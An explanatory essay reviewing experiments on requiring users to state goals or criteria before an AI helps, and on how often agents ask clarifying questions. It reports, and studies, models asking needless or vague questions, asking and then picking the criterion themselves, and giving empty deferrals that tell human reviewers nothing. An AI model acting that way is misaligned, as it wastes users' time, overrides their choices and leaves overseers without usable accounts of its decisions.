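Fixed criteria are better when other people have a claim to equal treatment. Job applicants who prepared for one set of criteria can fairly complain if the panel adopts another after meeting a candidate it likes. Judging everyone again only partly fixes this, because the panel chose the new criteria knowing who would benefit, and applicants may have left out evidence that the old criteria didn't require. A panel that wants to learn from examples can test its criteria on past applications, revise them as often as it likes, and settle them before opening the new applications. If it later finds a serious mistake, such as a requirement unrelated to the job, it should correct the mistake openly and give every applicant a chance to respond.

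This argument for fixed criteria doesn't depend on Uhlmann and Cohen's results. Even if hiring panels had no gender bias, they might still change the criteria to favour a friend or someone from the same university.

Hypothesis tests also need a standard fixed in advance, because choosing among outcomes afterwards raises the chance of a false positive. The usual threshold allows a 5 per cent chance of a false positive in a single test. If a researcher measures five independent outcomes and can decide afterwards which one counts, the chance that at least one gives a false positive is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. Justifying the choice afterwards doesn't lower that figure. Tierney and colleagues favour registered reports, in which reviewers assess the methods, predictions and analysis plan before anyone collects data. A researcher can still explore the data and revise the hypothesis, but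 needs new data to test the revised version. Fixing the standard in advance matters more with an AI agent, because it can try hundreds of analyses in the time a person would need for a few.

Revisable criteria suit design, writing and other exploratory work, where finding out what would be good is part of the task. Someone who asks for a "calm" poster may realise on seeing three drafts that they meant fewer words rather than paler colours. The change wrongs nobody, and holding the person to their first description would produce a worse poster. Recording the reason for a change is still useful, mainly because the AI can use it to revise the next draft. But a long written reason for every change of colour would be excessive, so the tool's designer might ask for one only when the change affects work the user has already approved.

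The hinge purchase falls between these cases. A private workshop owes potential suppliers little explanation, so its buyer can revise the criteria whenever they learn something from the records. A town council buying the same hinges has much less freedom to do this once it has invited bids under published criteria.

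## What experiments show about requiring thought or specification first

A gate takes up the user's time before any work starts, so it should improve something in return. Several experiments have tested steps similar to the hinge buyer's form. In each, software made some participants complete a step, such as deciding for themselves, describing a goal, writing down a position or examining a plan, before they could get help from an AI or act on its output. None of these experiments had people choose and weigh their own criteria and then checked whether the result met them. Their relevance to the form depends on how closely the required step resembles choosing criteria and on what the comparison group did instead.

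### Thinking before taking advice

In a 2021 experiment on cognitive forcing functions, Buçinca and colleagues showed pictures of meals to 199 people recruited online. Participants had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in each meal with a low-carbohydrate one that was similar in flavour. One group worked without the AI. Two groups immediately saw suggestions from a simulated AI, with explanations such as the estimated reduction in carbohydrates. One of these two groups also saw the AI's confidence when that confidence was low.

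Three more groups each had a different forcing step. The first had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion. The second had to make their own choice first and could change it after seeing the AI's. The third waited 30 seconds and saw a message that the AI was processing the image.

Together, the forcing steps significantly reduced overreliance compared with the explanations. They didn't eliminate it, since participants still followed some wrong suggestions on meals where they would have done better alone. Participants also gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. They found these designs more difficult, liked them less and trusted them less. (On average, the benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking.)

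The instructions in this experiment defined a good replacement, so participants did not choose a criterion. The researchers could measure overreliance only because they knew when the AI was wrong, but the weights on the buyer's form have no correct answer. The result is more relevant later, when the buyer reads the supplier report and needs to notice that the agent counted dispatch dates instead of arrival dates.

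### Describing the goal before the AI writes

The experiment closest to the buyer's form asked people to describe what they wanted before a chatbot drafted it. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) had 297 US adults each write two briefs with AI help. One was a proposal on whether a city should give its employees a four-day week, and the other advised a client on launching hybrid work. About half started with each topic.

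For the first brief, 144 people used an ordinary chat window beside a document editor. The other 153 had the same tools plus two panels, which appeared after they typed their initial request. In the first panel, they specified their goal: the message, the intended reader, the effect they wanted on that reader, the main objective, and the scope or depth. The second panel then offered ways to analyse the problem, a structure for the brief, and points it should address. A model generated the options from each person's request and earlier choices, and people could edit them or ask for different ones. For the second brief, everyone used the ordinary tools.

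#### The effect on the briefs

A language model scored all 594 briefs from 1 to 4 on seven qualities, including the clarity of the recommendation, the strength of the argument and feasibility. The researchers first removed headings and other formatting, because they had influenced the model's scores in an initial pass.

Briefs written with the panels scored 0.089 points higher on average after adjustment for participants' backgrounds (95 per cent confidence interval 0.023 to 0.155). The standardised difference, which is the gap between the averages divided by the typical spread of scores, was 0.29. If the scores follow a bell curve, a brief written with the panels would score higher than one written without them in about 58 of 100 random pairings, compared with 50 if there were no difference.

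The advantage was slightly smaller on the second brief, when nobody had the panels. The adjusted gap was 0.070 points. The standardised difference was 0.21, which is equivalent to the higher-scoring group winning about 56 pairings in 100.

Human raters saw a much larger gap than the model did. Two people rated each of 107 briefs, and those written with the panels scored 0.44 points higher on the first task and 0.43 higher on the second. However, these raters saw the original formatting, and briefs written with the panels had more visible headings. In the model's scores for the same 107 briefs, the gaps were only about 0.07, too small to distinguish from chance in that sample. The human and model scores agreed only moderately from brief to brief. The panels probably helped, but the estimated benefit depends on whether people or the model scored the briefs.

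The largest gap in the human raters' scores was on feasibility, at 1.2 points on the first task and 1.0 on the second. To score well, a brief had to set out realistic steps, a timeline and a way to measure success. A more generous layout alone seems unlikely to produce a gap that large.

#### What people carried over

Results from the second brief suggest why the advantage persisted. Kewenig and colleagues had a model score everyone's prompts for how clearly they stated the goal and how well they divided up the task. People who had used the panels earlier averaged 14.4 out of 39, and the others averaged 11.1. By the model's scores, their second briefs gained most on context and purpose, which includes writing for a particular reader. They may have learned from the first panel to tell the AI who would read the brief.

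Many people in both groups still left the specification to the AI. For the second brief, 37 per cent of those who had used the panels and 44 per cent of the others pasted in much of the task's wording as a prompt. Participants did both briefs in the same session, so the experiment can't show whether better prompting lasts until the next working day.

Three days later, a survey asked participants what topics they had written about. Among those who replied, 65 per cent of the panel group and 46 per cent of the comparison group remembered the first topic, while 54 and 38 per cent remembered the second. Only 159 people replied, and the estimates are very imprecise. The adjusted odds ratio for the first topic was 5.07, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 21. Remembering that an essay was about a four-day week also doesn't show that someone remembers the argument, let alone understands it better.

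#### The costs, and how close this comes to a gate

The first brief took an average of 27.8 minutes with the panels and 16.4 without them. Controlling for time spent barely changed the quality advantage, but this can't fully rule out a benefit from working longer because the researchers didn't assign people different amounts of time. On the second brief, both groups took just under 11 minutes.

People using the panels reported a higher mental workload (4.71 versus 3.96 on a ten-point scale), though the difference largely disappeared on the second brief. They also rated the AI less helpful (4.40 versus 4.77 out of 5). They felt less in control (3.78 versus 4.09), even though the panels gave them more to decide. The image editors in Amin and colleagues' study reacted similarly to AI-generated sliders.

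Kewenig and colleagues don't say whether participants could skip the panels and still get a draft. The second panel appeared only after a participant had specified the goal, and they say that the panels required people to analyse the task and make decisions. But participants could accept the second panel's suggestions unchanged, so using it didn't necessarily take much thought.

The researchers also did not register their analyses in advance, which matters more for the weaker results. The p-values were 0.037 for the second brief's quality and 0.046 for recall of the second topic, and a different reasonable analysis might have moved either above 0.05.

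For the hinge buyer, the main limitation is that the researchers decided what counted as a good brief. The panels contained questions about the reader and points to address, and the rubric gave higher scores to briefs that suited the reader and considered the consequences for those affected. The panels may therefore have improved scores partly by steering people towards what the rubric measured. The researchers did not test whether the finished brief came closer to what its writer wanted, which is the main purpose of letting a buyer set the criteria.

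The experiment also tested both panels together, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from stating the goal and how much from dividing up the task. It didn't include a fixed form with the same questions for everyone, such as a printed checklist. That might have achieved much of the benefit with less effort, or it might have had no benefit.

### Waiting compared with doing part of the work

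People who have to fill in a form also wait longer for the AI. If they use that time to think, a timer might work as well as a form and be much easier to build. Buçinca and colleagues tested forcing steps that included both a simple wait and a requirement to decide first, so their combined result does not separate the effects of the two.

In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) had 398 people in five countries write an essay of at least 200 words about the four-day week, using summaries of four sources. Then, without AI help, everyone judged eight AI-written passages about the same sources. Four contained an error, either a misreported finding or a conclusion that the evidence didn't support.

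One group wrote without AI, and another had an ordinary chatbot from the start. A third group began with a version of the chatbot that could discuss their ideas but could not write the essay for them. Text generation became available only when their draft contained a position and at least one supporting claim. A language model checked for both, and a ring on the screen showed their progress. Nine of the 107 people in this group never unlocked text generation.

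The fourth group also began with the guide, but what they wrote did not affect when they received text generation. Each person was due to receive it after the same number of minutes as a particular member of the third group. If that member had unlocked it after eight minutes, for example, the person would get it after eight minutes even with an empty page. Both groups had the guide and a similar delay, so a difference between them should come from having to write something to end the delay.

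| | No AI | Chatbot from the start | Unlocked by own writing | Unlocked at matched times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99 | 98 | 107 | 94 |
| Minutes writing | 22.6 | 23.3 | 28.0 | 27.6 |
| Minutes judging passages | 21.0 | 22.2 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Total minutes | 43.6 | 45.5 | 45.4 | 47.9 |
| Prompts sent | None | 3.4 | 7.7 | 5.4 |
| Share of essay copied from the AI | None | 47% | 27% | 25% |

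#### What the matched group can and cannot isolate

The researchers needed the third group's unlocking times before they could run the fourth, so they recruited the fourth group later. They randomly assigned people only among the first three groups. A difference between the third and fourth groups could therefore reflect differences between the people who signed up in each round.

The matching was also incomplete. Of the 94 people in the fourth group, 34 submitted their essays without receiving text generation. Twelve finished before they were scheduled to receive it, and eight had counterparts who never unlocked it. The other 14 did not receive it because a fault stopped the timer at 20 minutes.

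Of the remaining 60, 38 had not yet written a position with a supporting claim when text generation became available, and 16 of those 38 had written nothing at all. A delay can make people wait for the AI, but it doesn't ensure that they start writing first.

#### Faster judgements, similar accuracy

People who had to unlock text generation spent 4.8 minutes longer writing and 4.8 minutes less judging the passages than people who had the ordinary chatbot. The two groups' total times were almost identical. Compared with the matched group, those who had to unlock text generation spent about the same time writing and 2.9 minutes less judging the passages.

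Overall accuracy ranged from 61.6 to 66.4 per cent across the four groups, with no significant differences. When people in the unlocking group spotted a flawed passage, they identified the type of error correctly 90.4 per cent of the time, compared with 78.1 per cent for the ordinary chatbot group and 83.6 per cent for the matched group. Only the difference from the ordinary chatbot group was significant. Across all the flawed passages, including those people missed, the unlocking group found and correctly classified 44.2 per cent, the ordinary chatbot group 38.3 per cent and the matched group 44.7 per cent, with no significant differences.

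Su and colleagues suggest that people who engaged with the sources early had already done some of the thinking they needed for the second task, which would explain their faster judgements. But early thinking alone doesn't easily explain why the group without AI, who wrote everything themselves, took 21 minutes to judge the passages, 3.6 minutes longer than the unlocking group.

The guide may have contributed. People in the unlocking group sent about four-fifths of their prompts to the guide, and fewer than half of those who unlocked text generation used it. The ordinary chatbot group never had the guide, so comparing it with the unlocking group tests the gate and the guide together. Comparing the unlocking group with the matched group avoids this problem, but the late recruitment and the faulty timer affect that comparison.

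#### What happened to the essays

The researchers did not score the essays for quality, so the experiment can't show whether the gate improved the writing. Essays in all four groups were similar in length and about equally varied in content. People who had to unlock text generation and people in the matched group both copied much less from the AI than those with the ordinary chatbot. This suggests that the delay or the guide reduced copying more than the gate's condition did.

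Essays in the unlocking group also contained fewer counterclaims than those in the ordinary chatbot group. To pass the gate, people had to give a position and support for it, but not an objection. This may have encouraged them to argue one side, although the chatbot may have supplied the ordinary group with counterclaims that people wouldn't have written themselves.

Asking people to state a position is a poor substitute for asking them to state a criterion. For example, the hinge buyer might have to write "supplier A, because it is cheaper" on a form before the agent had looked at either supplier. Having committed to supplier A, the buyer might then choose criteria that favour it. Writing "on-time delivery matters most" also requires some thought, but leaves open which supplier to choose.

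This gate felt less burdensome to users than Kewenig and colleagues' panels did. People in the unlocking group rated their effort at 5.15 out of 7, compared with 4.47 for those with the ordinary chatbot. But the researchers found no significant differences in frustration, satisfaction, sense of control or willingness to publish the essay under their own name. Having the guide available throughout may have made the restriction easier to accept.

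#### How much time people have

The benefit of starting without AI also depends on how much time people have. Su and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, which varied when people could use a language model and how long they had. Early access helped critical thinking when time was short but could harm it when people had enough time. According to Kewenig and colleagues, people with enough time who began without unrestricted AI access also remembered the material better and produced better work overall.

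That experiment was about when people got help, not whether they stated a goal or criterion. Still, it is a reason not to apply one fixed rule to every user. A buyer whose bench will stop tomorrow may do better to see suggested criteria at once, while someone with a week to choose a supplier has time to make a list alone first.

Other experiments favour starting alone, though the benefits don't always show immediately. Su and colleagues cite work by Qin and colleagues (2025) in which writers who came up with ideas before getting AI help produced more original ideas than writers who had AI help from the start. Kewenig and colleagues cite an experiment by Wong and Qiu (2026) that required students to generate ideas before consulting a chatbot. This gave no advantage on the task itself, but led to the largest gains on a later task without AI.

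### Questioning a plan the AI has already made

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans in AI-Assisted Writing*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether a short exercise makes people review an AI's plan more carefully. The 214 participants did five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or reorganising the minutes of a council meeting. For each task, everyone saw the same AI-generated plan and draft. Three of the plans contained a planted error: an inappropriate step, a missing step or irrelevant extra steps.

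Participants rated how ready the AI's work was, did their assigned exercise, then rated the work again and wrote feedback. One group had to pick at least one step of the plan and say what the AI had assumed in choosing it. They could select an answer or write their own. A second group picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed". The researchers counted feedback that accepted a flawed plan or draft as overreliance.

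Overreliance on the AI was least common in the group that looked for assumptions and most common in the what-if group. The difference between these two groups was significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.008), but neither exercise differed significantly from clicking "Proceed". The direct comparison therefore doesn't establish that the assumptions exercise was better than no exercise, although many readers would take that from the abstract, which says the exercise "most effectively reduced overreliance".

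In a further analysis, which adjusted for individual differences and for the task, the result was in the opposite direction. Accuracy was 33 per cent in the assumptions group, compared with 52 per cent for people who did no exercise and 58 per cent in the what-if group. The odds of accurate feedback in the assumptions group were 0.45 times those in the group with no exercise. Taken at face value, this means the assumptions exercise made people worse at reviewing plans.

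But the scale in that analysis may be reversed, so that higher numbers mean more mistakes. The analysis ranks the four groups in the opposite order to the unadjusted results, and it shows higher accuracy on tasks with planted errors, where unadjusted accuracy was lower. In part of the appendix, Ghosh and colleagues also interpret the low figure for the assumptions group as fewer mistakes. If the scale is reversed, the analysis would support the claim in the abstract. But they label the outcome as accuracy, so without a correction the analysis is poor evidence for either conclusion.

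Neither exercise significantly changed the average workload across the tasks. Participants rated the two exercises combined as more helpful than either one alone, but the combination did not significantly reduce overreliance compared with any other condition. According to the abstract, users found the what-if exercise more helpful, but the difference between the ratings for the two single exercises wasn't significant. In separate interviews with 12 people who tried both, six preferred the assumptions exercise and four preferred the what-if exercise.

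All of this happened after the AI had made its plan and written a draft, so the experiment tested something closer to approving work than to choosing a standard for it. But looking for assumptions can reveal a standard that the AI chose. One interviewee noticed that a plan had prioritised one stakeholder's perspective over another's, although the task description hadn't explicitly asked for this. The hinge buyer could read "collect unit prices from both catalogues" and realise that the agent had assumed the choice would depend on price, but would still have to work out what standard to use instead.

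### Better work and lower satisfaction

In Kewenig and colleagues' experiment, the group that produced better briefs rated the tool lower. Buçinca and colleagues also found in 2021 that people gave lower ratings to what was more effective. People immediately notice the effort of answering questions, but they never see the weaker brief they would have written without the questions.

People may also fail to notice what they have learned. Those who used the panels were more likely than the comparison group to report breaking the task into smaller steps. They did not report setting clearer goals, even though they stated their goals more clearly in later prompts. Kewenig and colleagues suggest that people notice a list of steps because they can see it, whereas having a clearer goal may just feel like knowing what they want. They also point to research in which students learned more from active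 classes but felt they had learned less.

A designer who relied on satisfaction surveys would therefore risk removing a step that improved the work. But low satisfaction doesn't show that a step is useful, since people also dislike forms that don't help them. The designer has to measure the quality of the work separately, ideally by the standards of the person who asked for it.

The trade-off may be avoidable. Su and colleagues' gate required more effort without detectably lowering satisfaction, although they didn't show that it improved the essays. Comments from Kewenig and colleagues' participants suggest ways to make the questions less burdensome. Several people disliked having to specify everything at the start in limited time, some lacked the expertise to choose between goals, and one wanted to refine the first choices later. The researchers recommend spreading the questions throughout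 the work, explaining the choices, and supporting revision as well as planning. For the hinge buyer, that could mean giving a goal and one main criterion before the search, then setting exact weights only if the ranking depends on them, though these experiments didn't test that arrangement.

The total delay also depends on how often the gate appears. The panels added about 11 minutes to the first brief. A workshop that picks a hinge supplier once a year would hardly notice this, but someone who sends an agent 20 small requests a day would lose almost four hours a day if each request were delayed as long. The delay would probably shrink with practice, but if the steps are optional, people may start avoiding them long before then.

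The table compares the designs by their outcomes and costs.

| Study | Required step | Comparison | Main outcome | Cost | Closeness to choosing criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues | Click for the AI's suggestion, decide first, or wait 30 seconds | Suggestion and explanation shown at once | Less overreliance | Lowest ratings for the most effective designs | Distant: the instructions set the criteria |
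| Kewenig and colleagues | Describe the goal and divide up the task (unclear whether people could skip this) | Ordinary chat and editor | Slightly better briefs by the model's scores, with some carry-over; better recall of topics | 11 more minutes, higher workload, lower ratings for helpfulness and control | Closest: people set goals, but the researchers set the standard of quality |
| Su and colleagues | Write a position and one supporting claim | Ordinary chatbot; unlocking at matched times | Faster judging with similar accuracy; essay quality not scored | More effort and 5 more minutes writing than with the ordinary chatbot | Moderate: a real gate, but it asks for a conclusion |
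| Zhi, Kumar and Lee | Begin without AI | AI available early | Better critical thinking when people had enough time | Worse critical thinking when time was short | Distant: only the timing of access changed |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Identify an assumption in the AI's plan | A what-if exercise; no exercise | Less overreliance than with the what-if exercise, but no significant difference from no exercise | No significant increase in average workload | Moderate: it can reveal the AI's criteria after the plan exists |

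## Telling the AI in conversation to ask first

Instead of using a form, the hinge buyer could begin the request with "ask me for my criteria before you start". A developer could put the same sentence in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's messages. Either way, no code blocks the search, so the buyer gets a question only if the model applies the instruction.

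### How often models ask

Unless told to ask first, models usually just answer. In *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), typically 80 to 95 per cent of responses gave an answer and asked no question, although the models could recognise ambiguity when asked to judge it.

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, scored 25 models on six behaviours that they consider supportive of human agency. They tested clarifying questions with 500 simulated requests that each lacked crucial information. To test whether models leave important decisions to the user, they used 500 requests to make a major life decision, in which the simulated user promised to act on the reply and argued that the model should decide. Another model marked each reply out of ten, deducting points for listed faults, such as four points for a question that missed the most important gap.

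The average score for asking was 24.2 per cent, and 12 older models scored below 10. The newest models, GPT-5 (with and without extended reasoning), Grok 4 and Claude 4.1 Opus, scored between 62.2 and 81.4. The average for deferring decisions was 39.2 per cent, ranging from 59.5 for Anthropic's models to 17.8 for xAI's. The typical reply expressed hesitation but then recommended a course of action.

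These scores measure quality, so they don't show how often a model asked. They also rely on the premise that asking is the better response, though Sturgeon and colleagues accept that an experienced user may prefer an immediate answer based on assumptions. Each test was a single exchange in a chat, whereas an agent has tools and a task to finish.

In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested newer models as agents on 74 web tasks. A language model played users with 44 different profiles, rewrote each task in the user's own words and answered up to five questions. Information tasks involved finding and comparing things online, as the hinge search does. Action tasks required steps such as booking a trip or sending an offer.

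| Model | Asked at least once, information tasks | Asked at least once, action tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.0% | 53.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.8% | 49.3% |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 40.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 4.6% | 22.9% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 3.3% | 27.1% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 3.3% | 16.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.0% | 31.2% |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 6.4% |

Not every run needed a question, but the users left out more on information tasks, where the agents asked least.

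Some of the simulated users wanted to review the work before the agent completed an action. Agents asked a question in 78 per cent of those runs, mostly to confirm, compared with 16 per cent when the user told them to act. In some of the other 22 per cent, the agent may also have complied by handing over a draft and stopping. Telling the agent plainly to check first seems to make a large difference. But an agent about to send an offer has an obvious moment to check with the user. The hinge buyer needs the agent to ask before its first search, when nothing irreversible is about to happen.

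### How the instruction fails

The model may decide that the request is already clear enough. Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2026), in *Ambig-DS*, came closest to testing this for evaluation criteria. They removed the scoring measure from 61 machine-learning competition tasks. One task was to detect cactuses in aerial photographs, and without the measure an agent couldn't tell whether to submit probabilities or yes-or-no answers. In another 51 tasks, they hid which of two columns of data the agent was supposed to predict. Each of five agents could ask one short question before building anything, or decline.

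The results depended heavily on how the prompt described the option to ask. Under a conservative prompt, GPT-5.4 never asked about the missing measure, and Claude Haiku 4.5 asked on 5 per cent of those tasks. A permissive prompt produced many more useful questions, but also many about tasks that were already complete. On the complete versions of the column tasks, 88 per cent of Haiku's questions were about style. Gemini 3.1 Pro did very well on the column tasks under the conservative prompt, asking on 94 per cent of the ambiguous ones and none of the complete ones. But no combination of model and prompt worked well on both sets, so a buyer who finds a wording that works for suppliers can't assume it will work for other kinds of task.

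Models are also less likely to ask about an ambiguous request when it has a strong default interpretation. *ABISS* (2026) found this in tests of systems that turn questions into database queries. For example, a model that takes "better supplier" to mean "cheaper supplier" may not ask what the user means by "better".

Agents sometimes ask questions too late. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) recorded when agents asked them in 300 sessions of simulated office work. The agents asked 72 per cent of their first questions between a quarter and halfway through the work. Nobody had told them to ask at the start, so the figure describes their default behaviour, not how well they follow such an instruction. An agent that waited that long to ask the buyer about punctuality might already have read both catalogues looking for prices.

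#### Long conversations and later messages

The buyer may keep one conversation open for months and use it to buy varnish, screws and packaging after the hinges, so the instruction is far back in the text when a new purchase begins. The best evidence on whether prompted behaviour lasts comes from *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (Reani, Zhang and Tian, 2026), a study of tone. Reani, Zhang and Tian put instructions in the system prompts of three models, ran 100 scripted conversations of 100 turns with each model under each of three conditions, and had another model score all 90,000 replies.

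Reani and colleagues told models to be helpful but cold, without empathy or human-like language, and measured on seven-point scales how far each model's tone was from its usual one. Between the early and late parts of the conversations, this distance shrank from 2.71 to 1.96 for DeepSeek-V3, from 2.97 to 2.51 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 2.61 to 2.12 for GPT-4o-mini. The models drifted about twice as far back towards their usual tone in finance, medicine and mental health as in entertainment. An instruction to be sarcastic lost more than half its effect in two models but almost none in Gemini.

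Asking for criteria is different from maintaining a tone, and a model might follow a clear rule about when to ask more consistently. The three models in the study are also old or small by the standards of late 2026. Still, the results are a reason for the buyer to repeat the instruction with each new purchase.

A later message can weaken the instruction much sooner. If the buyer adds "I need this by noon, keep it short", the model has to weigh the request for speed against the earlier request to ask first. Sturgeon and colleagues found that an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was very sensitive to such additions. It scored 66.9 per cent on asking questions, but the score fell with almost any addition to the query, including a word limit. Other models and behaviours didn't show this sensitivity. The developer's instructions can also discourage asking, as they do in Claude Code's auto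 mode.

#### Asking and then guessing

A model can technically follow the instruction to ask first but still choose the criterion itself, by writing "Which matters more to you, price or punctuality? Assuming it's price, here is my comparison." In *ABISS*, when the database couldn't answer a question and the simulated user refused to clarify, models often guessed and wrote a query anyway. Similarly, a buyer who replies "I'm not sure" could get a report based on whichever criterion the model picks.

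### When the question doesn't help

An agent that asks questions may still ask about the wrong thing. Of the 609 questions that agents asked in Li and colleagues' experiment, only 24 per cent were about a requirement the user had left out. 53 per cent were about something the user had already said, and the rest were unrelated to any requirement.

In an example from *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), a user asks for the amount of an operating loss carryforward (past losses that a company can set against later tax) from a table covering two years. One model asks, "Could you provide more context?" The user repeats the request, and the model gives the wrong figure. Another model, trained to ask informative questions, asks which period the user means and gives the right figure. Asking the hinge buyer "Do you have any preferences?" would be as unhelpful as the first model's question,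 because the buyer needs to be told that suppliers differ in punctuality.

On long tasks, *LHAW* (2026) found that the most common fault was packing several questions into one. GPT-5.2 asked for too much clarification in 38 per cent of the trials in which it asked anything, while Gemini models tended to ask for too little. Asking more questions doesn't necessarily lead to better work. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, GPT-5.2 asked in 52 per cent of sessions and succeeded in 3 per cent, while Claude asked in 23 per cent and succeeded in 11 per cent. The models differ in other ways, so these figures don't isolate the effect of asking questions.

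Li and colleagues reran every task on GPT-6 Astra with a rule that the agent had to ask at least one question before acting. On the rewritten tasks, the share of requirements completed barely changed, from 43.4 to 42.1 per cent. On action tasks with the original, complete instructions, it fell from 58.3 to 47.2 per cent, although the uncertainty range for that fall reached zero.

The fall seems to have happened largely because the simulated user replied with constraints that weren't in the task. In one case from the main experiment, an agent asked which year the user meant, and all four simulated users gave a year for which the website had no data. All four runs failed, although the agent succeeded with the original instruction when it asked nothing. Real people know their own plans better, but they also invent answers to questions they aren't prepared for. Li and colleagues scored completion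 against the original task, so they may have counted some runs as failures even though the agent did what the user had just requested. The result is still evidence against requiring a question when the user has already given a full answer.

### People check less after answering questions

Clarifying questions also affect how carefully people read the result. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), Zheng, Zheng and colleagues had 180 people use an assistant for three everyday decisions each, such as buying a smart lock or renting a flat. Half received a recommendation immediately. The other half first answered two questions about their preferences, and the recommendation followed their answers.

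Two of the three recommendations broke a stated requirement. In the lock example, the user needed a lock installed within a week. The assistant asked whether the user wanted to install it themselves, then recommended an otherwise suitable lock that would take two weeks to arrive. Participants could catch the mistake by comparing the recommendation with the requirements shown beside it.

| | No questions | After two questions |
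|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the recommendation | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Accepted correct recommendations unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted faulty recommendations unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who answered the questions were more satisfied, felt better understood, and accepted more recommendations. Some of that increase was reasonable, because their recommendations better fit what they wanted. But the questions had nothing to do with whether a recommendation met the stated requirements, and people also accepted more of the faulty ones.

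The location of the mistake mattered as well. When it was in a part of the decision that a question had covered, people accepted 60 per cent of the faulty recommendations, compared with 43 per cent when it was elsewhere. They also pointed out the mistake less often, in 23 per cent of cases compared with 37. (The difference in how often the two main groups pointed out mistakes, 30 and 38 per cent, could be due to chance.)

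If the hinge agent asks about punctuality, the buyer may be less likely to notice that it used dispatch dates instead of arrival dates. A gate could have the same effect, since filling in a form also makes people feel that the software has understood them. Zheng and colleagues didn't test such a form, but their results are a reason to show the evidence for each criterion prominently in the final report.

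### A written policy compared with coded rules

*Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance* (De la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González, 2026) compared written instructions with rules in code, using invented banking cases. The experiment concerns limits on a model's decisions, so it applies to people's choice of criteria only by analogy. In both situations, a model given a written rule interprets the rule and also decides whether it has complied.

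In one version, a model read a written policy and decided whether to approve, approve with conditions, decline, escalate or defer each of 300 cases. In the other, ordinary code decided many of the clear-cut cases, for example by deferring any with a file less than 15 per cent complete. Code also checked the model's reasons in the remaining cases for length and repetition. The researchers then looked for empty deferrals, which told a human reviewer almost nothing about what was missing. A typical one might say that "further review is needed due to the complexity of the situation".

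With the written policy, 27 per cent of deferrals were empty, compared with 7 per cent with the coded rules. The second figure is low partly because the researchers automatically gave full marks to deferrals written by code. Of the deferrals the model itself wrote in the coded version, about 41 per cent were empty. The overall difference could also be due to chance (p = 0.16), because the model deferred few cases under the written policy. The difference was clearer when the researchers removed information from the files, with 45 per cent empty under the written policy and 9 per cent under the coded rules (p = 0.004).

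Accuracy on the ordinary cases rose from 42 to 91 per cent. But the researchers set the correct answers using rules about risk scores, warning flags and completeness, and the code used the same kinds of information, so the test's design guaranteed some of the gain. They tested only Llama 3.1 70B, an older model.

The experiment shows that code enforces a rule it can check, but that adding code around a model doesn't improve what the model writes. If the model asked the hinge buyer a vague question about what to put in the form, a gate wouldn't improve the question.

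### Why an instruction may still be the better choice

An instruction takes almost no effort to add, which may be reason enough to rely on one for someone who uses an agent twice a year. If the agent ignores the instruction on a cheap and reversible purchase, the buyer can start again.

An instruction also lets the model ask questions that a prewritten form would leave out. Suppose the workshop has 200 cabinet doors already drilled for hinges. A general supplier form would list price and punctuality, but a model that had read about the doors could ask whether the new hinges must fit the existing holes. The answer might rule out one supplier before the buyer assigns weights to the criteria.

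The model can also skip questions the buyer has already answered. If the request says "choose the supplier with the fewest late deliveries last year, and ignore price", a form that makes the buyer enter criteria again wastes time. Li and colleagues' results with forced questions suggest that the form could even introduce errors.

Asking one good question can recover much of the performance an agent loses when a criterion is missing. When the scoring measure was removed from Stoisser and colleagues' tasks, Gemini 3 Flash's average score fell from 0.31 to 0.22, then returned to 0.31 when it could ask. On the column tasks, GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.61 to 0.32 and recovered to 0.52. The answers came from a model that always had the correct answer and was always available, so these results are close to the best possible with one question. They still show that agents can use a criterion well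 once they have it.

### Training models to ask

Developers can also train models to ask, which would make the behaviour depend less on the buyer's wording. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent that, after training, asked a question on 85.6 per cent of vague instructions, leaving roughly one in seven without a question. Across all instructions, including those that were already complete, it judged correctly whether to ask in about 84 per cent of cases. The agents in the table above did far worse on information tasks, though the tests are too different for a direct comparison.

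*Position: Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* (Jo, De Simone and colleagues, 2026) argues that training models to recover missing information isn't enough. It compares an assistant that treats a half-formed request as a finished instruction to the broom in Disney's *Fantasia*, which Mickey Mouse enchants to carry water and which floods the room while he sleeps. Most training methods assume that users know what they want and have failed to say it. The paper argues that people often work out what they want during the task, so a model that produces a polished result too soon makes decisions the user hasn't reached yet.

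They propose training a model to identify the kind of task, estimate the user's progress, and choose help to match. Someone with only a vague idea for an essay would get questions about its main argument, while someone with a full outline might get a draft. The interface would show the model's estimate and let the user go back. The model would first help the hinge buyer work out what the workshop needs, and only then compare suppliers.

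Asking takes the user's time, so the model also needs a rule for when to do it. Jo and colleagues suggest minimising

E[M] + λC,

where E[M] is the expected cost of an unsuitable response, C is the cost of getting more information from the user, and λ is the weight the developer gives to that second cost.

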